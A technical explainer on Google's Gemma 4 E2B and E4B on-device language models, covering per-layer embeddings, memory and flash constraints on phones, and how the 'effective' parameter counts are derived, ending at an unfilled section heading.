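# Gemma 4 E2B and E4B: "effective" parameters and small models that run on the device

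## Small language models on phones and the Gemma 4 release

Gemma 4 is a family of language models that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released in April 2026. Anyone may download the models and run them on their own hardware. Google designed the two smallest, E2B and E4B, for phones, laptops and single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi. Both accept text, images and speech, and reply in text. The "E" stands for "effective" parameters, a count that leaves out some large lookup tables inside the models.

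E2B, with about 5.1 billion parameters in total, and E4B, with about 8 billion, are very small models by the standards of 2026. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from China, at 1.6 trillion. A trillion-parameter model runs on many chips in a data centre, whereas a phone runs on a battery and has a single small processor package and a few gigabytes of memory to spare.

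### From text to tokens and back

A parameter, or weight, is a number that training adjusts and that stays fixed while people use the model. Parameters make up nearly all of a model file. At the usual precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, a billion parameters take up 2 GB, so E2B's 5.1 billion take up a little over 10 GB. Developers can shrink a model by quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, E2B takes up roughly a quarter of the space.

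Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Gemma 4 has a large vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, which helps the tokenizer handle many languages without splitting their words into tiny fragments.

A token's number is only an index, so the model replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training from how the token is used in text. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings form a table with one row per token, and the software copies only the row it needs. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, E2B's main embedding table holds about 400 million parameters, which works out to roughly 1,500 numbers per token.

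These lists then pass through a stack of transformer layers, 35 in E2B and 42 in E4B. Each layer adjusts each token's list of numbers in two steps.

1. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The layer computes three shorter lists for each token, which engineers call its query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. In "Maria dropped the glass and it broke", this is how the numbers for "it" can pick up something from "glass".
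2. A feed-forward network then multiplies each token's list by large matrices, one token independently of another. In most transformers the bulk of a layer's weights sits here.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process to get the next one.

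### The KV cache, prefill and decode

The software stores each token's keys and values in the KV cache so that this loop doesn't have to recompute them every time the model adds a token. They can be reused because they depend only on the token itself and what came before it, and neither changes. The cache saves a lot of calculation but takes up memory, and more of it as the conversation gets longer. The small models need far less memory for the cache than 31B, the largest Gemma 4 model. By the Gemma Team's figures, 31B's cache takes 1.1 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens, even with its numbers compressed to 8 bits.

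A language model runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can work on many at once and use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. For each token, the chip must fetch the core weights (those used in the calculation for every token) again, and it does only a little arithmetic with each weight. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate, and decode speed mainly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights.

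Google reports that E2B, running on the main processor of a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, processes 557 tokens per second in prefill but only 47 in decode. At those rates, it would take about 1.8 seconds to read a 1,000-token prompt and about 6.4 seconds to write a 300-token answer.

### Why memory runs out before storage

A downloaded model is stored in flash, along with the phone's apps, photos and other files. Flash is plentiful and keeps its contents without power, but it is slow. Working memory, or RAM, holds what the processors currently need. It is many times faster than flash, but there is much less of it. Accelerator memory is the working memory that a graphics or AI chip uses. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, it consists of separate chips on the card, and a model that does not fit there runs much more slowly. Phones usually have one pool of memory shared by the main processor,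 the graphics chip and the AI chip, so a model competes for space with the operating system and other open apps.

Working memory is usually a tighter limit than storage for small language models on phones. Google's E2B package for its Pixel phones is a 3.11 GB download, according to Stegmüller's *Lokales KI-Modell*, and those phones have at least 128 GB of storage but only 12 or 16 GB of working memory. Google estimates that E2B needs about 11.4 GB to load at full 16-bit precision, which is less than a tenth of the storage on the most basic Pixel 10 but nearly all of its memory. Android shuts down apps when memory runs short. Phone makers can't simply add more, because memory prices have risen steeply, which Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model is designed to run* (2026) attributes to the AI boom.

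Fetching the core weights from flash as needed would be too slow. Suppose a compressed model has 2 GB of them. Good phone flash delivers around 4 GB per second, so reading them all for each token would take half a second, limiting the model to at most two tokens per second. Working memory that delivers 60 GB per second would allow thirty. An embedding table can stay in flash because the model needs only one row of it per token, a few kilobytes at most, which flash can supply quickly enough. Designers can therefore make a model larger without needing much more working memory by moving parameters from the matrices into tables, and E2B and E4B rely heavily on this.

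### Why developers want models on the device

Most chatbot users rely on models that run in data centres, which are far stronger than small models that run on the device. Developers who choose a small on-device model usually cite some mix of offline access, faster responses, better privacy and lower cost. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, lists the first three. A CMOtech UK report on the Gemma 4 launch mentions speed, privacy and cost.

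- **Offline use:** the model works on a plane, in a cellar or anywhere else without a connection.
- **Delay:** a request does not have to travel to a server and back.
- **Cost:** the developer pays no cloud provider for each request.
- **Privacy:** what the user types, says or photographs can stay on the device.

### The release of 2 April 2026

Google published Gemma 4 in four sizes: E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B. The launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, presented the larger two as models for personal computers and workstations and the smaller two as models for phones and other small devices. Google worked on the smaller two with its Pixel team and with Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design the processors in many Android phones. The announcement also traces the whole family to the research behind Gemini 3, Google's proprietary model line.

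31B is a dense model, so it uses all its layers' weights for every token. 26B-A4B is a mixture of experts. Its layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, plus one that always runs, and the model selects eight of the 128 for each token. The "A" stands for active parameters, the roughly 3.8 billion used to process a given token. Using only these makes the model fast, but the next token may need different experts, so the device must still hold all 26 billion parameters in memory. "A4B" and "E4B" therefore mean different things, and 26B-A4B needs several times as much memory as E4B.

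Google DeepMind's model card gives these figures for the family, including a fifth model, 12B, that followed in June:

| Model | Released (2026) | Layers | Context length | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 April | 35 | 128K tokens | Text, images, audio |
| E4B | 2 April | 42 | 128K tokens | Text, images, audio |
| 12B | 3 June | 48 | 256K tokens | Text, images, audio |
| 26B-A4B | 2 April | 30 | 256K tokens | Text, images |
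| 31B | 2 April | 60 | 256K tokens | Text, images |

Context length is the most text, including both prompt and answer, that a model can handle at once. 128K tokens is about the length of a novel. All five models can also take video, as a series of still frames, and all produce only text. The two smallest models accept speech and the two largest do not, though bigger models usually do more.

Each size comes in a pre-trained version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which Google DeepMind trained further to answer requests. The training data end in January 2025, so a phone running E2B offline has no information about later events unless the user or an app adds it to the prompt.

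Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Google had issued earlier generations under its own terms, which barred a list of uses and required anyone who passed the models on to impose the same limits. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the models, including in commercial products, as long as they pass on the licence and existing notices and mark the files they have changed. "Open-weight" still describes the models more exactly than "open source", because Google DeepMind released the weights but described the training data only in general terms.

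On launch day, Google also said in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) that Gemma 4 was the foundation of the next Gemini Nano, the model it builds into Android for apps to share. It told developers that code written for Gemma 4 would run unchanged on phones with Gemini Nano 4, which it expected later in the year.

### Releases since April

Google first added drafters, very small companion models that speed up decoding by proposing several tokens for the main model to check at once. On 3 June, Google released the 12B model, which fills the wide gap between E4B and 26B-A4B. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) pitched it at laptops. Two days later, Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* announced compressed checkpoints (saved sets of weights), including a version of E2B that needs about 1 GB of memory. The technical report followed in July.

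On 14 July, at a developer event in India, Google presented a version of E2B for the Tensor Processing Unit, the AI chip in its Pixel phones. It runs on the Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL and 10 Pro Fold. According to Stegmüller, the software kit that developers need for it was still in beta, so the release was more for app developers than for phone owners.

Google had counted 400 million Gemma downloads at the April launch, and by 20 August *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported a billion. Both totals cover every Gemma model since the first generation, and one developer can download a model many times, so they are a poor measure of how many people use E2B or E4B.

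As of early December 2026, Google had released no successor to either model. Its official documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models* (Google DeepMind), still led with Gemma 4 in late November. The newer Gemma releases have other purposes. EmbeddingGemma 2, introduced on 6 October (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*), turns its inputs into embeddings for uses such as search and does not write text. CellGemma, released at the start of December, predicts how human cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. Google DeepMind built it on E4B (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*).

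## How per-layer embeddings work

In an ordinary transformer, each token gets one embedding at the start, and every layer builds on it. Hugging Face explains in *Welcome Gemma 4* (2026) that this embedding therefore has to contain everything about the token that any later layer might need. In E2B, the embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers. In the later layers, the same number of entries has to hold both the information about the original token and what the model has picked up from the surrounding text.

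Per-layer embeddings (PLE) give each layer its own small embedding for every token in the vocabulary. For "glass" in "Maria dropped the glass and it broke", E2B looks up the usual embedding of 1,536 numbers, plus 35 shorter lists of 256 numbers, one for each of its 35 layers. Training sets all of these numbers, so layers 3 and 30 can receive quite different information about "glass".

Grootendorst, a Google DeepMind employee who wrote an illustrated guide to the models, uses the word "cat" as an example. An early layer's embedding might mark it as a noun that a verb usually follows, and a later layer's might relate it to pets. Grootendorst calls this a simplification. The real entries are unlabeled numbers, learned in training because they improved the model's predictions.

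E2B's tables store 256 numbers for each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary at each of its 35 layers. That comes to about 2.35 billion parameters, nearly half the model. E4B has 42 layers, so its tables hold about 2.82 billion. Hugging Face describes the number of parameters PLE adds as modest, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. PLE does add little computation, however.

Google DeepMind first used PLE in Gemma 3n, and the three larger Gemma 4 models do not use it. Raschka, who has written an independent implementation of E2B and E4B, sees no technical barrier to using it in larger models. However, larger models may already have so much capacity that the extra embeddings would add little, and their designers can add capacity with a mixture of experts.

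### From one token to 35 vectors

Small details of the calculation matter when writing software to run these models. In *Add docstrings for Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE) pipeline*, a change that added explanatory notes to Hugging Face's Transformers library, a contributor called PLE "complex and underdocumented" and said this made it hard to implement correctly in other programs. The formulas below follow the library's source file for Gemma 4, *modular gemma4*.

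E2B builds each layer's vector from a table part and a projected part. The table part comes from the PLE table. The Transformers code keeps a token's 35 lists end to end in a single row of 8,960 numbers (35 × 256), so it copies one row and cuts it into 35 pieces. It also multiplies every number by 16, the square root of 256:

$$a_\ell = 16 \, T_\ell[t]$$

Here $t$ is the token's number in the vocabulary, $\ell$ is the layer, and $T_\ell[t]$ is the list of 256 stored numbers. If the squares of 256 numbers add up to one, a typical entry is about 1/16 in size, and the factor of 16 brings it up to about one.

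The projected part comes from the main embedding $x$, the same 1,536 numbers that enter the first layer. A learned matrix $P_\ell$ turns them into 256 numbers for each layer:

$$b_\ell = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\left(\frac{P_\ell \, x}{\sqrt{1536}}\right)$$

RMSNorm, or root-mean-square normalisation, divides each number in a list by the typical size of the numbers in that list, then multiplies it by a factor learned in training. This keeps the numbers in a steady range whatever their original size.

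The model then adds the two parts:

$$p_\ell = \frac{a_\ell + b_\ell}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Adding two unrelated signals of equal size gives a signal about 1.4 times as large, and dividing by the square root of two brings it back to the original size.

The model calculates the projected part from the main embedding before any layer has run, so for text it contains no information from neighbouring words. Hugging Face's term for it, "context-aware", is therefore misleading for text. The word "glass" gets the same 35 vectors in a sentence about dropping a glass as in one about recycling glass. An engineer could in principle calculate the finished vectors for the whole vocabulary once and store only those.

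The projection may still be useful in training. Training updates a row of the PLE table only when that row's token appears in the text, but it updates the projection matrix on every token. A rare word can therefore get a reasonable vector from the projection even if its row has had little training.

### What a layer does with its vector

A layer uses its PLE vector last, after attention and the feed-forward network. Call the token's 1,536 numbers at that point $h$. The layer then does the following:

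1. It multiplies $h$ by a matrix $G_\ell$ to get 256 numbers and passes them through GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces strongly negative ones to almost nothing. The result is the gate, $g_\ell = \mathrm{GELU}(G_\ell h)$.
2. It multiplies the gate and the PLE vector $p_\ell$ entry by entry.
3. It multiplies the result by another matrix, $U_\ell$, to get back to 1,536 numbers, and normalises them.
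4. It adds these to $h$ and multiplies the total by $s_\ell$, a single number stored for that layer.

In one line, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$h' = s_\ell \left( h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(U_\ell \, (g_\ell \odot p_\ell)\big) \right)$$

The next layer starts from $h'$. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, $s_\ell$ is used to keep the numbers small enough to fit a 16-bit format.

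At a given layer, the table supplies the same vector for "glass" in every sentence, but the gate depends on context because $h$ already reflects the rest of the sentence. Suppose three of the vector's 256 entries are 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, and the matching entries of $G_\ell h$ in this sentence are 2.0, −3.0 and 0.1. GELU turns the latter into about 1.95, −0.004 and 0.05, and multiplying them by the vector's entries gives 1.56, 0.005 and 0.03, so only the first stays large. In a sentence about recycling, $h$ would be different, and the gate might let the second entry through instead.

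Grootendorst explains that this might help because the vectors give each layer information about the original token. That information then doesn't have to be carried up from the first layer, which leaves more of the 1,536 entries free for working out what the text means.

PLE adds few core weights, as almost all the weights it adds are in the lookup table. The matrices for the projected part, the gate matrices and the matrices that lead back to full width each hold about 13.8 million weights across all layers. Together they hold about 41 million, or roughly 2% of the 1.87 billion weights that the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists for E2B's layers.

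### Images and sound

Images and speech have no token numbers. Separate encoders turn them into soft tokens, vectors that take the place of token embeddings in the input. The PLE table has no rows for soft tokens, so the Transformers code gives them all the row for the padding token, a filler that software normally adds to make texts the same length.

The table, which makes up nearly all of PLE's parameters, gives these positions nothing specific to their content. Hugging Face's launch guide concludes that they receive "neutral per-layer signals", but that is true only of the table part. The code calculates the projected part after putting the real soft tokens into the input, so a patch of sky and a patch of a face get different vectors.

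Developers sometimes feed a model embeddings instead of token numbers. Because the per-layer lookup needs those numbers, the Transformers code then has to recover each one by searching the main embedding table for an exact match, and it stops with an error if it can't find one.

### Why the tables can stay in flash

A phone can leave the PLE table in flash because a token's row depends only on its ID, so the software can look up the row before the layers run. During prefill it has the IDs for the whole prompt, and during decode it has the next ID as soon as it picks the next token. It can fetch a token's values for all 35 layers together.

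The experts in 26B-A4B can't be read from flash in advance like this, because each layer selects its experts based on the token's current state. The selection isn't known until the calculation reaches that layer, and a slow read from flash at that point would delay it.

The per-layer embeddings also involve little data. At 4 bits (half a byte) per number, one token's 8,960 values take up about 4.5 KB, compared with about 0.94 GB per token for the layers' own weights at the same precision. At 50 tokens per second, the embeddings come to 0.22 MB per second.

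| Data E2B reads in decode, at 4 bits | Per token | At 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| PLE values for all 35 layers | 4.5 KB | 0.22 MB per second |
| Weights of the layers | 0.94 GB | 47 GB per second |
| Main embedding table, for scoring the next token | 0.2 GB | 10 GB per second |

Reading the layers' weights moves roughly 200,000 times as much data as reading the per-layer embedding (PLE) values. Phone flash storage that delivers 4 GB per second is thousands of times faster than the PLE values require.

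The main embedding table looks much like the PLE table, but it belongs in working memory because the model needs all of it to produce output. At the start, the model looks up only one row per token, but at the end it multiplies its result by the whole table to score every token in the vocabulary.

Real flash traffic would be somewhat higher than calculated, because flash typically delivers data in blocks of about 4 KB, so a 4.5 KB row means reading two or three blocks. Each read also takes time to start, typically around a tenth of a millisecond, but this is short compared with the 20 milliseconds the model spends on each token at 50 tokens per second. Even in prefill, at the Galaxy S26 Ultra's 557 tokens per second, the rows would add up to only 2.5 MB per second.

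Whether the tables stay out of accelerator memory depends on the software that runs the model, according to AI Engineer's *Gemma 4 Deep Dive* (2026), an annotated write-up of a talk by the Google DeepMind researcher Cassidy Hardin. A program that loads the whole model file into a graphics card's memory gets no memory saving from PLE.

### Do the tables improve the model?

In that talk, Hardin says PLE lets E2B and E4B outperform earlier small Gemma models by a wide margin. The comparison can't show what the tables contribute, because Gemma 3n also had them and Google DeepMind made other changes between the two generations. For example, it added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

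An ablation, which compares models trained with and without one part while keeping everything else the same, would be better evidence. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* contains no ablation of PLE. Raschka writes, "We have to take Google's word here", and would like to see E2B compared with ordinary models of 2.3 billion and 5.1 billion parameters.

An ordinary 2.3-billion-parameter model would need about as much calculation and working memory as E2B does with its tables in flash, so if E2B did better, the tables would be worth the storage they take up. An ordinary 5.1-billion-parameter model would have as many parameters as E2B but use nearly all of them in the calculation for every token. Comparing the two would show how much less a parameter contributes to performance in a table than in a matrix.

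The closest published test gave evidence against using the lookup table. Dua and Schechter Vera built EmbeddingGemma 2 from a pre-trained Gemma 4 model. They removed the lookup table but kept the projected part and the gate, then compared this version with one that had the table. They tested both on MMEB-v2, a benchmark of 78 tasks involving images, video and visual documents such as slides and PDFs.

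| Version | Overall | Images | Video | Visual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection only | 55.46 | 54.67 | 47.82 | 62.37 |
| Projection and lookup table | 55.07 | 54.57 | 47.13 | 61.76 |

The table has no rows for images, so it could hardly have helped much with them. But Dua and Schechter Vera report that removing it brought similar improvements on text-only tasks, where it was most likely to help.

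The result is a reason to doubt that the tables are essential, but it doesn't establish whether E2B needs them. The differences are small and come from an intermediate version of the training recipe. EmbeddingGemma 2's text model is also much smaller than E2B, at 271 million parameters, and it produces only embeddings. Stored information about individual tokens might matter more in a model that has to generate names, dates or code. The experiment also kept the rest of PLE, so it didn't test what the projected part and the gate contribute.

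*STAPLE* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added embedding tables to 12 layers of an already trained text-generating model and trained it further. They then removed tables without retraining the model. The average score on ten benchmarks fell from 45.59 to 41.28 with the last four tables removed, to 36.94 with the last eight, and to 32.17 with all of them.

The losses were largest in mathematics and programming. Removing all the tables lowered the score by 31.08 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and by 27.40 and 23.17 points on the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval. The score fell by only 7.08 points on MMLU, which tests general knowledge. This pattern is odd if the tables mainly store facts. The test format may partly explain it. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model that guesses still gets about a quarter of the answers right, while one wrong step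 can ruin a calculation or a program.

The drop shows that the model had come to depend on its tables, but not that the tables had made it better than it would have been without them. *STAPLE* points out that the other weights had adapted to the tables during the extra training, so removing the tables does not bring back the original model. Removing a transformer's feed-forward layers without retraining would also ruin it, even if a different design could have done the same job.

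### Embedding tables in other models

In 2026, several research groups studied large lookup tables as a way to give language models more capacity with little extra computation. Many of their designs use N-gram embeddings, which assign a row to a short run of tokens instead of a single token. "New York" can then have its own row, separate from those for "new" and "York". DeepSeek's Engram uses N-gram tables. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) argues that extra parameters can improve a model more in embedding tables than in additional experts.

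That paper also compares N-gram embeddings with per-layer embeddings, but its version of PLE differs from the one in Gemma 4. In many current models, the feed-forward network multiplies a token's list by two matrices, uses one result as a gate for the other, and multiplies the product by a third matrix. The paper's PLE replaces one of the first two multiplications with a table row:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_d \left( \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g \, x) \odot E(t) \right)$$

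$W_g$ and $W_d$ are the two matrices that remain, SiLU is a function similar to GELU, and $E(t)$ is the row for token $t$. STEM, a 2026 design by Sadhukhan and colleagues, makes the same substitution. The substitution replaces a large matrix multiplication, which could respond to context, with a table row that depends only on the token. E2B keeps its feed-forward networks whole and adds the PLE step after them, so results for the substitution, good or bad, are weak evidence about E2B.

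*Beyond N-gram* (2026), which is closer to Gemma's case, compares an ordinary transformer with a version that has token-based tables in every layer, both trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. It found that how well a table row trains depends mainly on how often its token occurs. A few tokens make up much of any text, and most of the vocabulary is rare. This should matter for Gemma 4, whose 262,144 tokens cover many languages. E2B stores 8,960 PLE numbers for every token, however rare, so a good part of its 2.35 billion table parameters may have learned very little.

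The same researchers found that some layers need the token's information again more than others. They measured how closely each layer's output still resembled the original embedding, and the resemblance varied with depth. E2B gives every layer the same 256 numbers per token. The researchers also found that when a layer has several parallel tables, the tables receive nearly the same tokens and learn nearly the same things. This doesn't apply to Gemma, because E2B has only one list per token in each layer.

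The Qwen team's experiments raise the question of whether a model needs tables in every layer. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the team kept the total size of its N-gram tables fixed and tried placing them in a single layer, from layer 1 to layer 25, and in pairs of layers. No depth was consistently best, and splitting the parameters between two layers didn't consistently help. The team settled on a single table at layer 2, which lets the software fetch the rows from main memory while the chip works on layer 1.

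The timing trick also works for E2B, because its rows also depend only on token numbers. The finding about a single layer probably doesn't apply to E2B. An N-gram table can grow by adding rows for more of the huge number of possible word combinations, but a table with one row per token can grow only by making its rows longer. If E2B put all its PLE parameters into one layer, each token would get 8,960 numbers there, almost six times the width of the model. Spreading them over 35 layers is more natural. Google DeepMind could have used every second layer instead, and no published test shows whether that would have made E2B worse.

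Gemma's tables also return the same row for "bank" in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. The gate can weaken or strengthen entries, but it can't fetch different ones. *MoME* (2026) explores a lookup that depends on context as well as on the token. The models tested include some with 125 million to 600 million parameters. Such a lookup might make better use of a table's capacity, but it would lose some of PLE's advantage on phones, because the software can't fetch a row in advance if the choice depends on a calculation the model hasn't done yet.

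If a phone keeps the tables in flash, even a small gain in quality could justify them, because they take up about 1.2 GB of storage at 4 bits and add roughly 2% to the weights in E2B's layers. On a computer whose software loads everything into accelerator memory, the same 1.2 GB could instead hold 2.3 billion ordinary parameters. In that case, E2B should be compared with ordinary models of about 5 billion parameters, but nobody has published a controlled comparison.

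## What the "effective" parameter count includes

Google lists E2B at 2.3 billion effective parameters and E4B at 4.5 billion. The count includes the weights in the text model's layers and main embedding table. It excludes the PLE tables and the encoders that turn images and speech into soft tokens.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the size of each part, so anyone can check this by adding the sizes. The figures below are in millions of parameters.

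| Part | E2B | E4B | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the layers | 1,870 | 3,940 | Yes |
| Main embedding table | 400 | 670 | Yes |
| **Sum of the effective parts** | **2,270** | **4,610** | |
| PLE tables | 2,340 | 2,820 | No |
| Audio encoder | 305 | 305 | No |
| Image encoder | 150 | 150 | No |
| **Sum of all parts** | **5,065** | **7,885** | |

For E2B, the layers and the main embedding table have 2.27 billion parameters, which rounds to Google's 2.3 billion. Adding the other three parts gives the total of about 5.1 billion. The exact size of the PLE tables (262,144 × 256 × 35) is 2,349 million, slightly more than the figure in the report, but the rounded total stays the same.

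E4B's effective parts add up to 4.6 billion parameters, but Google states 4.5 billion, and the report doesn't explain the difference. The size of the published file supports the higher number. TheStageAI's *gemma-4-E4B-it-qat*, the page for a compressed version of E4B, lists the uncompressed original at 15.88 GB. At two bytes per parameter, that is 7.94 billion parameters, and subtracting the PLE tables and the encoders leaves nearly 4.7 billion. The difference is too small to matter on a phone, though 4.6 billion would normally round to 5B rather than 4B.

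The effective count includes the main embedding table because the model multiplies by all of it to score the next token. Embeddings make up 400 million of E2B's 2.3 billion effective parameters, but Google DeepMind's model card lists "2.3B effective (5.1B with embeddings)", which could easily lead a reader to think the smaller figure excludes them. Researchers who study how models improve with size sometimes leave out every embedding table, which gives E2B only 1.87 billion parameters.

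Neither the effective count nor the total includes the drafters. Google publishes them as separate files, and Hugging Face lists the ones for E2B and E4B at just under 80 million parameters each.

### Why the encoders are left out

About a sixth of the roughly 2.8 billion parameters outside E2B's effective count belong to the encoders, but many explanations of the "E" mention only the PLE tables. The model card attributes the whole gap between the total and effective counts to these tables, and Grootendorst writes that per-layer embeddings make the models "effectively" 2 and 4 billion parameters. A set of research notes, *Gemma 4 E2B & Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE)*, places all of the parameters outside E2B's effective count in embedding tables.

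The names would not fit if Google left only the PLE tables out of the effective count. E2B would then have 2.7 billion effective parameters and E4B would have 5.1 billion, so Google would presumably have called the larger model E5B.

Google deliberately left the encoders out of the effective count when it introduced the term with Gemma 3n. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* divides that model's parameters into text, visual, audio and per-layer embedding parameters. Gemma 3n's E2B loads more than 5 billion parameters when run in the standard way. A program can cut this to 1.91 billion by keeping the per-layer embeddings in fast local storage and skipping the visual and audio parameters. It can load the visual and audio parameters when it needs them, if the device has enough memory.

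The effective count excludes both the encoders and the PLE tables. A text-only app can delete the encoders because it doesn't use them. It can move the PLE tables to flash but can't delete them, because every layer needs its row for every token.

Hardin blurs this difference in the talk that AI Engineer wrote up, where she contrasts the parameters "required to operate the model" with the model's total. Her description fits the encoders, which a text-only app doesn't require, but not the PLE tables, which E2B does require. More precisely, the effective parameters are the ones that a text-only app must keep in working memory.

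Google also leaves the image encoder out of the parameter counts of its larger models. The layers and embedding table of 31B add up to 30.7 billion parameters, which matches the total on the model card, so that total excludes the 550-million-parameter image encoder. The 25.2 billion stated for 26B-A4B also excludes the encoder. Among the models with separate encoders, only E2B and E4B have stated totals that include them.

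### Total parameters

The total parameter count includes every stored weight, but published totals for the same model can differ. For Gemma 3n's E2B, NVIDIA's *Gemma 3n e2b-it Overview* gives about 4.4 billion parameters, Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* gives 5 billion, and Google's Hugging Face page for the model, *gemma 3n e2b*, gives 6 billion. NVIDIA describes its figure as the base model plus the per-layer embeddings, so the figure probably leaves out the encoders.

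Gemma 4 E2B's total parameter count is 2.2 times its effective count, while E4B's is 1.7 times. The PLE tables grow only with the number of layers, which rises from 35 in E2B to 42 in E4B, while the weights in the layers more than double. If Google had added PLE to the 60-layer 31B model, the tables would have held about 4 billion parameters, or 13% on top of the existing weights, so the choice between effective and total parameters would hardly matter at that size.

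### Active parameters

Effective parameters are different from the active parameters of a mixture of experts, though people often confuse them. 26B-A4B has 3.8 billion active parameters, fewer than E4B's effective ones, so it does slightly less calculation per token. But Google tells developers to load all 26 billion parameters, more than five times as many as E4B needs in working memory when its PLE tables are in flash.

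The number for E2B would barely change if Google counted active parameters instead. Each token uses the text model's weights plus 8,960 of the 2.35 billion parameters in the PLE tables, for a total of about 2.3 billion. A name such as "5B-A2B" would describe E2B's calculation correctly, but developers would expect to need working memory for all 5 billion parameters, even though the ones a token doesn't use can be stored elsewhere.

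Google itself mixed the terms "effective" and "active" in its launch announcement, writing that E2B and E4B "activate an effective 2 billion and 4 billion parameter footprint". 88plug's *Gemma4-E2B-W4A16*, the page for a compressed copy of E2B, calls it a "2B-active multimodal MoE" (mixture of experts) and says it has 128 experts. E2B has no experts. The description seems to mix in details of 26B-A4B, which does have 128.

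### Measured memory use

A parameter count is a property of the model, while memory use also depends on the device and the software. Google ran E2B on several devices and recorded the peak memory used by the main processor:

| Device | Running on the main processor | Running on the graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra | 1,733 MB | 676 MB |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 607 MB | 1,450 MB |
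| Windows laptop with an Intel Lunar Lake chip | 3,505 MB | 3,540 MB |

E2B had 2.3 billion effective parameters in every run, yet the highest peak memory figure is almost six times the lowest. Moving the work to the graphics chip reduced peak memory on the Samsung phone but raised it on the iPhone. The differences probably come from how the software divides the model between chips, what it copies, and which memory the operating system attributes to the program. Nobody can infer the parameter count from one of these measurements, or predict the measurement from the count alone.

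### How many parameters a device has to hold

Adding up the parts of each model still shows how many parameters a program has to keep in working memory. The total depends on where the program stores the PLE tables and whether it uses the encoders.

| Setup | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, PLE tables in flash | 2.3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Text, images and speech, PLE tables in flash | 2.7 billion | 5.1 billion |
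| Text only, PLE tables in working memory | 4.6 billion | 7.4 billion |
| Everything in working memory | 5.1 billion | 7.9 billion |

The effective count is exactly right for a text-only app that leaves the PLE tables in flash. Google recommends leaving out encoders an app doesn't need, and it describes its smallest version of E2B as text-only and "without Per-Layer Embeddings". The quoted phrase can only refer to working memory, because the phone still has to store the tables.

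If the app also accepts photos and speech, the encoders add 20% to E2B's count and 10% to E4B's. An app could reduce this by loading each encoder only when the user attaches a photo or starts speaking, but the user would then have to wait briefly.

The effective parameter count understates the accelerator memory E2B needs if a program loads the PLE tables there too. E2B then takes up as much room as an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA warns that standard implementations of Gemma 3n do load all the parameters, including these tables, onto the graphics card.

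Google's documentation for Gemma 4 is also written for this case. Its estimate of the memory needed to load E2B at 16 bits corresponds to 5.1 billion parameters once the included 20% margin is removed. The documentation also acknowledges that the models need more memory than their effective counts suggest. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, however, estimates memory for text-only use from the effective counts, so its 16-bit figure for E2B is less than half the documentation's.

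Such a program loses the memory saving but keeps most of the speed. The chip still reads only one row of the PLE tables per token and does about as much calculation as it would for an ordinary 2.3-billion-parameter model. On a desktop graphics card, E2B can therefore need as much memory as a 5-billion-parameter model while generating text at closer to the speed of a model half that size.

### How many parameters the user downloads

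The total is the right count for a download, since the user has to fetch and store the PLE tables wherever the software later puts them. TheStageAI compresses E4B for Macs and iPhones, partly because the models are compact by effective parameters but their files are much larger once the PLE tables are included. Its software always downloads the PLE tables but downloads the encoders only if the developer asks for them. Leaving out the encoders brings E4B down from 7.9 to 7.4 billion parameters.

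The sizes of Google's own packages also follow the total parameter count more closely than the effective count. E4B's package is 1.4 times as large as E2B's, and E4B has 1.6 times as many parameters in total and twice as many effective parameters. The match with the total isn't exact because developers can compress some parts of a model more heavily than others.

The difference has confused users. In the Hugging Face discussion *Why is Gemma 4 2B same size as Gemma 3 12B?*, SatyaUdayB asked why two models with such different parameter counts both took up roughly 8 GB. Another user replied that E2B is really a 5B model. A Google employee called the "2B" "a compute-efficiency metric, not storage size" and pointed to the PLE tables.

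The PLE tables only partly explain why the two files were about the same size. Even counting all its parameters, E2B has less than half as many as a 12-billion-parameter model, so the files must have used different levels of quantization. SatyaUdayB had suggested this possibility, but the Google employee did not address it.

### Is the label fair?

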